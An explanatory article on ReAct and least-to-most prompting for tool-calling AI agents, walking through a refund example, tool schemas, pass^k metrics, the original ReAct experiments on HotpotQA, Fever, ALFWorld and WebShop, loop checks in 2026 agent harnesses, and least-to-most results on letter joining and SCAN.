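# ReAct and least-to-most prompting as planning methods for AI agents that call tools

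## How a language model becomes an agent that calls tools

ReAct and least-to-most prompting, both from 2022, are methods for getting a large language model to work through a task in steps. ReAct (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) has the model alternate written reasoning with actions such as a web search. Least-to-most prompting has the model split a problem into easier subproblems and solve them in order.

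Designers of AI agents still use both ideas. An agent is a language model that an ordinary program runs in a loop. The model writes an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes the next action. Companies use agents to answer customers, repair software and process documents. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that many of these agents still alternate between reasoning and action, as in ReAct.

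### Prompts, exemplars and written reasoning

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and continues it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A prompt may contain only a question, or it may also contain instructions, documents and exemplars, which are worked examples for the model to imitate. Exemplars steer a model without retraining. For example, if a prompt contains several questions that are each followed by a short answer, the model is likely to give a short answer to the next question.

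Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, without taking any outside actions. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) did this by adding worked reasoning to the examples in the prompt. One test question described a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 after an example that gave only a final answer. After an example that worked through a similar problem about tennis balls, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. With eight worked examples, the largest models more than doubled their scores on a set of school maths problems. Models much below 100 billion parameters did not benefit.

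Two of the paper's control experiments help explain the gain. In one, the model wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning; in the other, it wrote the reasoning after the answer. Neither variant did noticeably better than ordinary prompting. The extra text seems to help only when it contains the intermediate steps and comes before the answer, which can then build on them. But written reasoning can't supply a fact that is missing from both the prompt and the model's training, such as whether a particular parcel arrived on time, so the model needs a tool to look it up.

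A model can use only what it learned in training and what fits in its context window. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* compares the window to a working memory. The window holds up to a million tokens in the company's current models, and the instructions, tool descriptions, tool results and the model's own output all take up space. A larger window only partly helps with long tasks, because accuracy and recall decline as it fills.

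### The refund task

One small task will serve as an example throughout. A customer of an online shop asks for a refund on the cheaper of their last two orders if it arrived late. The agent has three tools:

- `list_orders` returns the customer's recent orders and their prices.
- `get_delivery` returns the promised and actual delivery dates of one order.
- `refund` pays back the price of one order.

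Order A cost $40 and came two days late, while order B cost $25 and came on time. The cheaper order, B, was not late, so the right outcome is no refund. An easy mistake is to refund A because it was late.

The task resembles those in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service benchmark. Its retail half has 115 tasks and 15 tools, seven of which change the shop's database. A program scores each run by comparing the database at the end with the single correct final state. On the refund task, the correct outcome leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that did nothing would also pass this comparison. τ-bench guards against some such cases by also checking that the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed, which here would be that order B arrived on time.

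### One tool call, step by step

Suppose the agent has already called `list_orders`, so both orders and their prices are in the context. It now needs the delivery record for order B.

The developer has described each tool in advance with a schema, a machine-readable statement of the tool's name, its purpose and the arguments it accepts. In the format of OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, the schema for the delivery tool could look like this:

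```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "get_delivery",
  "description": "Returns promised and actual delivery dates for one order.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "An order identifier returned by list_orders"
      }
    },
    "required": ["order_id"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
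}
```

The program sends this schema to the model along with the conversation. The model receives only the tool's description, not its code, so a vague description can lead to a bad call even when the tool works.

The model then writes a tool call, a structured request with a tool name and arguments. Here the tool is `get_delivery`, and `order_id` is set to `B`. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The program reads the request, looks up the order in the shop's records and gets the two dates.

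The result a tool returns is called an observation. The program adds it to the context with an identifier for the call that produced it, because a model may write several calls at once. The program then sends the model the accumulated context, which consists of the schemas, the customer's message, and the earlier calls and their results. The model writes either another call or a reply to the customer. In the simplest version, the loop continues as long as the model's output contains a tool call.

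Yao and colleagues formalize this loop in the ReAct paper. At step *t* the agent has a context *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), where each *o* is an observation and each *a* an action. The language model serves as the policy π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ), which gives the probability of each possible next action in that context. Between actions, the model may also write a thought, which is text addressed to itself, such as "B is cheaper, so check B's delivery". A thought changes the context but not the shop's records.

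A schema constrains the form of a call but doesn't make its arguments correct. OpenAI's "strict" setting, for instance, makes the arguments match the declared structure. A call to `refund` with `order_id` set to `A` fits its schema even when the refund is a mistake, and a program that checks nothing else will pay out $40. Mistakes also do more harm with some tools than with others, since a needless call to `refund` gives money away while one to `get_delivery` wastes only a little time and money.

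### From prompts to training

The 2022 methods relied on prompts. In ReAct's main experiments, the model had no special training in using tools, and its parameters stayed fixed. It learned the format of thoughts, actions and observations from one to six examples in the prompt.

That began to change in June 2023, when OpenAI announced in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) that it had fine-tuned, or further trained, two models to detect when a request called for a function and to respond with arguments in the right format. In a blog note on the announcement, Willison described the feature as "effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern". A year later, the best models in τ-bench did consistently better with built-in function calling than with ReAct written out as plain text.

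Developers now start training models on tool use much earlier and do much more of it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes adding records of agents at work well before the final stage of training. The team then trained a separate version of its largest model on tool use by reinforcement learning. In this method, the model acts in a test environment, a checking program scores the outcome, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The team merged this version with four others into a single model.

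ReAct is also used to produce training data. In *WEFT*, Mao, He and colleagues (2026) run the same synthetic tasks through ReAct and two other control programs and train on the successful runs. They found that a failed run is not reliable evidence that the agent made a mistake, because the tool may be broken, the task impossible or the checker wrong. Three rounds of finding and repairing such faults cut the rate of tool-call errors in the selected training runs by 45.5%, with the tasks and the number of runs held fixed.

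The 2022 results may not fully apply to current models. They measured what a prompt could get a model to do when it had little or no training in calling tools. Current models have had a lot of that training, so the same prompt may help less or even make them perform worse. OpenAI warns developers that adding examples may hurt the performance of its reasoning models, roughly the opposite of the advice a reader would have taken from the 2022 papers.

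### What planning means for an agent

Planning here means choosing actions and their order, and the order can matter as much as the choice. In one τ-bench task, a customer wanted to exchange two items. The shop's rules allowed only one exchange call per order, so the agent had to collect the details of both items before making the call. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, chose the right tool but called it too early. It exchanged one item straight away and then could not exchange the other.

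Any planning method involves three separate choices: when to make the plan, how finely to split the task, and who keeps the agent to the plan. Discussions of agents often treat these as one choice, and many disagreements about "planning" concern only one of the three.

An agent can plan before it acts or as it acts. An upfront plan is a list of steps fixed before the first action. For the refund task, the plan might be to list the orders, pick the cheaper one, get its delivery record, and refund it if it was late. With interleaving, thoughts, actions and observations alternate, so each action can depend on earlier results. *Understanding the planning of LLM agents* (2024), a survey, makes a similar distinction between methods that divide up the whole task first and methods that divide it as they go. An upfront plan is easy to inspect, and it works well if the world stays as the plan assumed.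 *The Horizon Gap* (2026), another survey, bases the case for planning first on that condition and finds that research has moved towards interleaving and search as environments grow less predictable. The refund plan above would not work as written if the two orders cost the same, because it has no rule for a tie.

Decomposition means splitting a task into subproblems, some of which depend on the answers to others. The refund request divides into two questions: which order is cheaper, and did that order arrive late? The second depends on the first. If the split loses that connection, the second question becomes whether any recent order arrived late. The answer is yes, which leads to the wrong refund. A finer split gives more places to check the work, but also more places to lose such a connection. The developer settles part of this through the design of the tools. OpenAI recommends combining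 functions that the agent always calls in sequence, so the model no longer chooses their order.

Enforcement of an agent's plan gets less attention than it deserves. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compares three arrangements. In the first, the agent has no explicit plan and picks one action at a time. In the second, the model writes a plan that stays in the context while the same step-by-step loop runs, and the model may or may not follow it. In the third, the model chooses a type of plan, and a control program makes execution follow that structure. The model and control program that carry out a plan are together called the executor.

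Enforcing a plan helps only to the extent that the plan contains the right conditions. For the refund task, a control program could block any call to `refund` until `get_delivery` had returned a late date for the same order. This check would stop a refund on B, but it would allow one on A, which was late, unless the program also compared the prices.

The three choices combine freely. An agent can write a detailed plan upfront that nothing enforces, or interleave planning and actions under a program that enforces a few strict rules. Oota and colleagues test one plan type that generates several candidate plans, runs each of them and keeps the best result. That is reasonable in a simulation that can restart for each plan, but in a live shop the agent might already have issued refunds while running the plans it then rejects.

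### Success once and success every time

An agent can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time, because models usually pick each token partly at random and customers phrase the same request in different ways. A single success rate therefore doesn't show how consistently the agent completes the same task, which a business would want to know.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent succeeds in 90% of independent runs of a task, its pass@8 is almost exactly 100%, but its pass^8 is only about 43% (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). Pass@k suits work such as coding, where someone can test several attempts and keep a good one, while pass^k suits a refund desk, where every customer gets one attempt and a wrong payment is hard to reverse.

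To estimate pass^k and pass@k, researchers run each task *n* times and count the successes, *c*. The estimate of pass^k for a task is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), and that of pass@k is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. Averaging each estimate over the tasks gives the benchmark score.

That averaging makes the scores harder to interpret than the 90% example suggests. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench in 2024. Their best agent, which also used GPT-4o, solved about 61% of retail tasks in a single run and had a pass^8 just under 25%. If every task had been equally hard, its pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.61⁸ ≈ 0.02), so the agent must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever.

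## ReAct and its four original experiments

When Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct in 2022, researchers mostly studied reasoning and acting separately. Chain-of-thought prompting involved no actions, while other systems had a language model choose actions in games or on websites without writing out any reasoning about the goal. ReAct had the model write its reasoning and its actions in one stream of text.

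The ReAct paper reports four experiments: two on questions and claims that a model could look up in Wikipedia, one on a text game set in a household, and one on a simulated online shop. The scores are success rates from single runs, though the authors repeated the household game with six different prompts.

### Thoughts as actions

In an ordinary agent, the policy π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ) picks each action from a set *A* of things the environment can carry out, such as a search or a refund. ReAct enlarges this set to *Â* = *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language, meaning any text. An action from *L* is a thought. It returns no observation and only adds to the context, *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, *â*ₜ), which the model then uses to choose its next action.

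The procedure is short:

1. The program gives the model the exemplars and the task.
2. The model writes a thought or an action.
3. After a thought, the program adds it to the context and lets the model continue.
4. After an action, the program carries it out and adds both the action and the observation to the context.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model writes a finishing action or reaches a step limit.

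Because *L* has no limits, a system trained from scratch would struggle to learn which sentences help, so the method depends on a model that already writes sensible text. Yao and colleagues mainly used PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. To make the exemplars, people solved a few tasks by hand and typed their thoughts alongside their actions.

How often thoughts appear depends on the task. For questions, ReAct uses dense thoughts, with a thought before every action in a fixed cycle of thought, action and observation. For tasks with dozens of actions, it uses sparse thoughts. The exemplars for these tasks contain thoughts only at a few useful points, such as the start of a new subtask, and the model's output determines where the next thought appears.

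Most of the comparison methods use the same exemplars as ReAct with parts deleted. Removing the thoughts gives an "acting only" prompt, removing the actions and observations gives a chain-of-thought prompt, and removing all three leaves a standard prompt with only questions and answers. The comparisons are fairly clean because the underlying tasks stay the same.

The closest earlier work was *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022), which presented a robot system that kept adding feedback to a language model's prompt, such as whether the robot's last movement had succeeded, which objects were in view, or how a person had answered a question. Much of this monologue came from outside the model. In ReAct, the model writes the thoughts itself, and they can include things that no sensor reports, such as a guess that a knife is in a drawer.

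### The refund task as a ReAct trace

In the refund task, a customer wants money back for the cheaper of two orders if it arrived late. With dense thoughts, a successful run could look like this:

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need the last two orders and their prices. | `list_orders[]` | A: $40. B: $25. |
| 2 | B is cheaper, so only B's delivery matters. I need its dates. | `get_delivery[B]` | Promised 3 May, delivered 3 May. |
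| 3 | B arrived on time, so the customer's condition is not met and no refund is due. | `finish[No refund: order B, the cheaper one, arrived on time.]` | The run ends. |

The second thought is the most important because in it the agent compares the two prices and decides which order to check. That decision stays in the context for the third step. An acting-only agent has the same tools but nowhere to record the comparison, so it would have to choose `B` as an argument without writing out why. With chain-of-thought prompting alone, the model could not look up the prices and might make them up.

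Nothing in the method checks a thought, however. A mistaken one at step 2 could still have led to a refund for order A.

### HotpotQA and Fever

In *HotpotQA* (2018), Yang, Qi and colleagues describe a collection of 112,779 questions, most of which need facts from two Wikipedia articles. One asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of the album "Apple". The article on Mother Love Bone names the member, the singer Andrew Wood, and a second article gives his former band, Malfunkshun. Like the refund request, the question has two parts, and the second depends on the answer to the first.

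Fever tests fact-checking. It contains 185,445 claims, according to *CFEVER* (2024), a paper on a similar Chinese dataset. Annotators took sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages and rewrote them as claims. Other annotators marked each claim as supported, refuted or impossible to settle with the available information. *CFEVER* cites an estimate that 87% of the claims need only one Wikipedia page, which makes Fever an easier search task than HotpotQA.

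In the ReAct experiments, the model received only the question or claim, without the relevant articles. It had three actions:

- `search[entity]` returns the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page with that name. If there is no such page, it returns five similar page names.
- `lookup[string]` returns the next sentence on the current page that contains the string, like the "find" command in a browser.
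- `finish[answer]` gives the answer and ends the run.

ReAct deliberately used much weaker search tools than were available at the time, so that the model would have to work out what to look for. One of its six HotpotQA exemplars asks for the elevation range of the area into which the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building, extends. The first search finds the right page, but its opening doesn't mention an eastern sector. A lookup of that phrase on the page leads to the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" returns a note that the name has two meanings, so the next thought specifies the one in the United States, and that page gives the answer, 1,800 to 7,000 feet. The exemplar demonstrates both the format and two recoveries from unhelpful results.

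PaLM-540B scored as follows, in percent. HotpotQA counts only answers that match the reference answer exactly.

| Method | HotpotQA | Fever |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain-of-thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Chain-of-thought, majority of 21 samples | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Acting only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct first, then chain-of-thought majority | **35.1** | 62.0 |
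| Chain-of-thought majority first, then ReAct | 34.2 | **64.6** |
| Best specially trained systems | 67.5 | 89.5 |

On its own, ReAct scored below both chain-of-thought and the standard prompt on HotpotQA, although neither of those could look anything up. On Fever, it beat chain-of-thought by 4.6 points. Fever claims often depend on a single detail that a search can check. For example, one claim gave 2010 as the release year of the American film *Reign Over Me*. ReAct found the actual year, 2007, and rejected the claim, while chain-of-thought accepted it. On each benchmark, ReAct scored about two points higher than acting without thoughts.

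The majority method in the third row has the model answer each question 21 times, with some randomness, and takes the most common answer. Yao and colleagues combined it with ReAct through two rules for switching:

- **ReAct first:** if ReAct has not answered within seven steps on HotpotQA, or five on Fever, use the majority answer.
- **Chain-of-thought first:** if the most common answer makes up less than half of the samples, use ReAct.

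Under the first rule, a long run is a sign that the search has stalled. The data support this, since only 0.84% of the correct HotpotQA runs used all seven steps. But the rule catches only missing answers, so the program never switches if ReAct finishes on time with a wrong one. Under the second rule, disagreement between samples is a sign that the model's own knowledge is unreliable.

Both combinations beat the majority method alone, and they matched its 21-sample results with only three to five samples. The best scores, 35.1 on HotpotQA and 64.6 on Fever, come from opposite orders, but the summary table in a blog post by Yao and colleagues lists them in one row as the best combined method. A developer who had to pick one order in advance would have scored about one point lower on HotpotQA or two and a half points lower on Fever.

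### What grounding bought and what it cost

To see why ReAct and chain-of-thought scored so similarly on HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues read 200 runs by hand, 50 with correct answers and 50 with wrong ones for each method. They labelled them as follows:

| | ReAct | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| **Among correct answers** | | |
| Correct reasoning and facts | 94% | 86% |
| Made-up reasoning or facts | 6% | 14% |
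| **Among wrong answers** | | |
| Reasoning error | 47% | 16% |
| Search found nothing useful | 23% | – |
| Made-up reasoning or facts (hallucination) | 0% | 56% |
| Right answer that did not match the label | 29% | 28% |

ReAct and chain-of-thought failed about equally often, but for different reasons. Chain-of-thought mostly failed by inventing facts. When the sample is scaled up to the whole benchmark, these hallucinations account for failures on roughly 40% of all questions. Access to Wikipedia eliminated hallucinations from the ReAct sample, but reasoning errors became the main cause of failure, at roughly 34% of all questions, and useless searches accounted for another 17%.

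Many of the reasoning errors were loops in which the model kept repeating the same thought and action. The authors suspected greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. This is plausible because a failed action adds little new to the context, so the most likely continuation may hardly change. They suggested, but did not test, a decoding method that considers several continuations. They also blamed the fixed cycle of thought, action and observation for reasoning errors, since it leaves less freedom to structure an argument than a free chain of thought does.

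Some search failures were more ordinary. A search for "goddess frigg" found no page, and the model had to try again with "Frigg". An uninformative result often derailed the reasoning that followed. On Fever, one claim placed the Soyuz spacecraft in the American space program. ReAct searched for both, found no page that mentioned the two together, and answered that there was not enough information. The correct answer was "refuted". Chain-of-thought did worse and supported the claim, but grounding encourages ReAct's kind of mistake because the model assumes there is no evidence when the page doesn't address the claim directly.

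The 0% covers only 50 wrong answers on one benchmark, and 6% of ReAct's *correct* answers rested on made-up reasoning or facts. One of those runs shows that an agent can retrieve real text and still reason about the wrong thing. The question was which of two board games came out first, San Marco or About Time. The model found a page about a district of Venice, then failed to find one on About Time and described it as a 2013 film. It answered San Marco, which happened to be right.

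Nearly three in ten of the "wrong" answers were acceptable but didn't match the label, such as "Israeli" where the dataset had "Israel-American". A few labels were also out of date. On one question about the size of a hotel, ReAct found the current figure but was marked wrong because the hotel had grown since the dataset was created. If the mismatched answers are counted as right and the lucky correct answers as wrong, both methods score near 46%, and the remaining difference is not meaningful with samples this small. For an agent that will call tools, the kind of error matters as much as the score, because a person can spot a failed search or a loop in the trace but can't tell that a date is invented just by reading it.

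### ALFWorld

ReAct's largest gains came from tasks with many actions. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated household in which an agent moves around and handles objects by typing commands. The six types of task include putting a clean knife on a countertop and examining an object under a lamp. The agent doesn't know where things are and must search for them. When a command fails, the game displays only "Nothing happens".

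The ReAct experiments used 134 games set in rooms absent from the training data. A game can have more than 50 locations and take an expert program more than 50 steps to solve. For each task type, the authors wrote out three solved games with sparse thoughts and made six prompts from them, one for each ordered pair of games.

The best of ReAct's six prompts solved 71% of the games. The best acting-only prompt solved 45%, and the best of eight trials of BUTLER, an agent trained to imitate expert play, solved 37%. The paper's abstract reports the difference between ReAct's and BUTLER's best trials as a gain of 34 points. ReAct's average over the six prompts was 57%, 20 points above BUTLER's best, and its worst prompt solved 48%, more than the best trial of either alternative.

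The headline also overstates the effect of the thoughts in other ways. Acting-only prompts beat BUTLER by eight points, so that part of the gain came simply from using a large language model. BUTLER was also not the strongest system available for comparison. According to a footnote in the ReAct paper, other researchers had done much better by fine-tuning GPT-2, a far smaller language model, on the game's 3,553 training tasks. Yao and colleagues left that system out of the comparison because it had been trained on all the task types together.

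Comparing ReAct with acting only is more informative because it isolates the effect of thoughts, but the size of the gap depends on how one picks the prompts. The paper gives no average for acting only, but ReAct's average of 57% and average relative gain of 62% imply roughly 35%. The scores by task type add up to more solved games than the overall scores do, apparently because the table takes the best prompt for each type separately. By that count, ReAct solved 101 of the 134 games (75%) and acting only solved 85 (63%). This reduces the gap from 26 points in the overall scores to 12, though ReAct still matched or beat acting only on every type. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, later disputed that interleaving causes these gains.

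One game from the paper shows what the thoughts may have contributed. The task was to put a clean knife on a countertop. The acting-only agent found a knife at the second place it looked, carried it to another countertop and tried to wash it in a sink without first going there. The game returned a message that nothing had happened, and the agent cycled through the same commands until the run ended. ReAct found a knife only at the eleventh place it looked, but after picking it up, it wrote that it next had to go to the sink and clean it, and then did so.

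Yao and colleagues also tested thoughts in the style of *Inner Monologue*, which restated the goal and the current subtask before nearly every action. These thoughts did not note when a subtask was finished, choose the next one or suggest where an object might be. The best prompt of this kind solved 53% of the games, 18 percentage points fewer than ReAct. In the knife game, this version wrote that it needed "a clean knife", picked up a dirty one, put it on the countertop and then repeatedly tried to put it there again. The result suggests that the content of the thoughts matters more than their number. The experiment did not test Huang and colleagues' own system, which got its feedback from detectors and people.

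### WebShop

In *WebShop* (2022), Yao, Chen and colleagues describe a copy of an online shop with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 instructions written by crowd workers. An agent searches, opens product pages, selects options such as size or colour, and buys one item. A program then computes a reward between 0 and 1:

*r* = *r*_type × (matched attributes + matched options + price within budget) / (requested attributes + requested options + 1)

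The price term is 1 if the product is within the budget and 0 otherwise. The factor *r*_type lowers the reward for a different kind of product that shares some attributes, such as butter in place of plant-based meat. A run counts as a success only if *r* = 1. Any product that meets all the requirements qualifies, even if the instruction's writer had another one in mind.

With one example in the prompt, ReAct succeeded on 40.0% of 500 test instructions. Act-only prompting reached 30.1%, about the same as agents trained on human demonstrations (29.1%). The best human shoppers in the original study succeeded 59.6% of the time. They looked at more products and reworded their searches more often, which the prompted models rarely did.

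ReAct raised the average reward from 62.3 to 66.6 out of 100, a much smaller gain than in the success rate. Its thoughts probably helped most with meeting the last requirement or two, which turned an almost suitable purchase into a correct one. The difference was larger in one published pair of runs, where the instruction asked for a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for under $50. The acting-only agent opened the first search result, a 100-pack of strawberry banana crisps for $85, and bought it without choosing any options, for a reward of 0.125 out of 1. ReAct first wrote down why the top two results did not fit, then opened the third, chose the right flavour and pack size, and got the full reward.

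### Fine-tuning and editable thoughts

Yao and colleagues also fine-tuned two smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 and 62 billion parameters, on HotpotQA. They had the largest model produce ReAct runs, kept 3,000 that ended in a correct answer, and trained the smaller models to reproduce them.

With prompts alone, ReAct was the worst of the four methods on the smaller models, apparently because a few exemplars were not enough to teach both reasoning and acting. After fine-tuning, it was the best. The 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on ReAct runs beat every prompting method on the 62-billion model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion model beat every prompting method on the 540-billion one. Fine-tuning on standard or chain-of-thought answers helped much less. The authors think this is because such training teaches a model to memorize facts, some of them wrong, while ReAct runs teach it how to look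 facts up. This result fits the later shift from prompts to training on tool use. The experiment also shares a weakness with later training pipelines, because a filter that checks only the final answer will let through some runs that reached it by luck, like the one about San Marco.

The ReAct paper also makes two claims about people who supervise an agent. The first is that ReAct runs are easier to interpret, because a reader can see which facts came from Wikipedia and which from the model, and can inspect the reasons behind an action. A reader can tell the sources apart when the tool's results appear word for word in the trace. It is less certain that the thoughts show the reasons behind an action. In the banana-chip run, the last thought before the purchase named the pack of six, but the model then clicked on the pack of sixteen. The action was right and the stated reason was wrong, so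 a supervisor who read only the thoughts would have expected a different purchase.

The second claim is that a person can steer the agent by editing its thoughts. In one ALFWorld game, the agent was failing because of a false statement in a thought. A person deleted that statement and added hints to a later thought, and the agent then succeeded. This took two edits instead of dozens of typed commands. Changing an action in an acting-only run might not have the same effect, because the text would not show the mistaken belief behind it. But the evidence is a single example, and the authors left a systematic study to future work.

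None of the four experiments could do any damage. The model could read Wikipedia but not edit it, and the shop took no real orders. The researchers chose these limits deliberately and warned that an agent connected to other environments might take harmful actions.

### ReAct-style loops in 2026

The 2022 scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the loop is still standard. In *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues studied the source code of eleven agents, nearly all for programming, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They classify all eleven as variations on ReAct. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines of code, yet its reported results are in the same range as those of far larger systems. Most of the extra code in those systems handles things like safety, recovery and the user interface.

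The label is now used loosely, however. In several of these agents, the model writes a batch of calls and the program runs them in parallel, so an action no longer has to wait for the previous observation. Aider, one of the eleven, has no tool-call loop. Its program applies the model's edits, runs checks on the code and sends any errors back to the model, up to three times by default.

Developers have also changed where the thinking happens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still prints a ReAct prompt much like the original, with a rule to think before every action. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) can instead send the conversation to a separate thinking model that has no tools before asking for an action. The stated reason is that models with tools tend to act too quickly. Thoughts and actions are still interleaved, but the program now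 controls when the thinking occurs.

The loops that Yao and colleagues found in 2022 remain a practical problem, and runs have become much longer. HotpotQA runs stopped after seven steps, whereas Huo and colleagues note that agents often take more than 40 to resolve an issue in a software project. *VReAct* (2026), which proposes adding outside checks to ReAct, points out that a stuck ReAct agent keeps producing actions instead of reporting failure.

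Many developers therefore have the program check for repetition. As Barbaste and colleagues describe, Gemini CLI aborts after five identical tool calls and, in long runs, also uses a model to check whether the agent is stuck. After three identical calls, OpenCode, an open-source agent, asks the user for permission to continue. Hermes, another open-source agent, adds a warning to the context after two identical failures and can stop the run after eight, but that hard stop is off by default. Developers don't all agree that such checks are necessary. Codex has none, and the developers of Pi, another agent, left them out on principle, along with any limit on the number of steps.

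## Least-to-most prompting and its original experiments

Least-to-most prompting appeared a few months before ReAct and addressed a different weakness of chain-of-thought prompting. ReAct lets a model look up facts it lacks, while least-to-most prompting is meant for problems harder than the exemplars in the prompt. A model that has seen worked examples with two or three steps often fails on a question that needs ten, even when every step is of a familiar kind. Researchers call success on such questions easy-to-hard generalization.

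In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Zhou, Schärli and colleagues took the method's name from educational psychology, where it describes a graded series of prompts that help a student learn a skill. They tested the method on word lists, simple commands, maths problems and questions about short texts, using models with no tools and no extra training.

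### Decomposition, then solving

The method has two stages:

1. **Decomposition.** The prompt contains exemplars of problems split into subproblems, followed by the new problem. The model writes a list of easier subproblems.
2. **Solving.** The program sends the model one subproblem at a time. Each prompt contains exemplars of solved subproblems, then the subproblems answered so far with their answers, then the next subproblem. The original problem comes last.

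Let *M* be the model, *P* the problem, *D* the decomposition exemplars and *E* the solving exemplars. The first stage gives (*q*₁, …, *q*ₙ₋₁) = *M*(*D*, *P*), and the program sets *q*ₙ = *P*. The second stage computes *a*ᵢ = *M*(*E*, *q*₁, *a*₁, …, *q*ᵢ₋₁, *a*ᵢ₋₁, *q*ᵢ) for each *i* in turn, and *a*ₙ is the final answer.

In the refund task, with the prices and delivery dates already in the prompt, the model would first answer that order B was cheaper. The next prompt would include that answer, so "that order" in the question "Did that order arrive late?" could only mean B.

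### Joining last letters

One test task is to join the last letters of the words in a list, so that "think, machine, learning" gives "keg". Chain-of-thought prompting does this perfectly when the test lists are as long as those in the exemplars, but does much worse on longer lists.

The decomposition stage turns a list into a series of growing sublists: "think", then "think, machine", then "think, machine, learning". The model did this without error on lists of up to 12 words. The solving prompt has two exemplars:

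- **Base case:** the last letter of "think" is "k" and the last letter of "machine" is "e", so "think, machine" gives "ke".
- **Recursive step:** "think, machine" gives "ke" and the last letter of "learning" is "g", so "think, machine, learning" gives "keg".

The recursive step starts from the previous answer and adds one letter. It works for a list of any length, as long as the model has already solved the list without its last word. For the new list "worm, jackson, widow, car", the model wrote "mn", then "mnw", then "mnwr".

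The chain-of-thought prompt used the same two lists, but its second exemplar started from scratch, naming "k", "e" and "g" and joining all three at once. On a 12-word list, the model therefore had to join 12 letters in a single step. In all five failed chain-of-thought runs printed in the paper's appendix, the model named every letter correctly but joined them incorrectly. For "pattern, vote, afterwards, solemn", it listed n, e, s and n but wrote "ness", perhaps because that is a common word ending.

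Zhou and colleagues tested 500 lists of each length with code-davinci-002, a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Method | 4 words | 6 words | 8 words | 10 words | 12 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Chain-of-thought, 2 exemplars (same lists) | 84.2 | 69.2 | 50.2 | 39.8 | 31.8 |
| Chain-of-thought, 8 exemplars | 91.0 | 79.8 | 56.8 | 46.8 | 38.4 |
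| Least-to-most, 2 exemplars | 94.0 | 88.4 | 83.0 | 76.4 | 74.0 |
| Least-to-most, 4 exemplars | 96.0 | 92.0 | 84.6 | 80.2 | 76.6 |

Prompt length does not explain the gap. The chain-of-thought prompt with eight exemplars was more than four times as long as the least-to-most solving prompt with two, but it scored 38.4% on 12-word lists, compared with 74.0% for least-to-most.

Least-to-most prompting still lost accuracy as the lists grew. A 12-word list takes 11 solving steps, because the first step handles two words. If the steps fail independently, 74% accuracy over 11 steps means each step succeeds about 97% of the time (0.97¹¹ ≈ 0.72). The same calculation gives 97% to 98% at every other length, so the steps seem to have been about equally reliable at all lengths.

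Most of the remaining errors were still joining errors. Zhou and colleagues examined 20 failures at length 12, and 19 involved a dropped or extra letter. At length 4, seven of 20 failures occurred instead because the model used the recursive step where it needed the base case. It treated "upper" as a list it had already solved, with the answer "er". These base-case errors disappeared when the prompt had four exemplars instead of two.

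The method has no way to recover from a wrong intermediate answer. In one published run, the model correctly reached "yett" after four words. It then had to add an "r" but wrote "yettar". The next three steps added the correct letters to that wrong answer, so the run ended with "yettarely" instead of "yettrely".

### Translating commands in SCAN

The most striking result came from SCAN, a benchmark of more than 20,000 simple commands that a model must translate into sequences of actions. The commands combine a few words by fixed rules. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) explains that "and" joins two parts in the order written, while "after" reverses them. "Look thrice after jump" therefore becomes JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK.

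SCAN's length split tests easy-to-hard generalization directly, because the training examples have short action sequences and the test examples have longer ones. Ordinary neural networks trained on this split do badly on the test examples.

Zhou and colleagues wrote two sets of exemplars for this task. The first has eight, which show how to split a command. For example, "look around right thrice and walk" becomes "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk". The second has 14, which show how to map commands to actions, starting with single turns and building up to phrases such as "walk around left", which means turning left and then walking, repeated four times. To save space, the model wrote repeated actions in Python notation, such as "LOOK" * 2, and a script expanded them.

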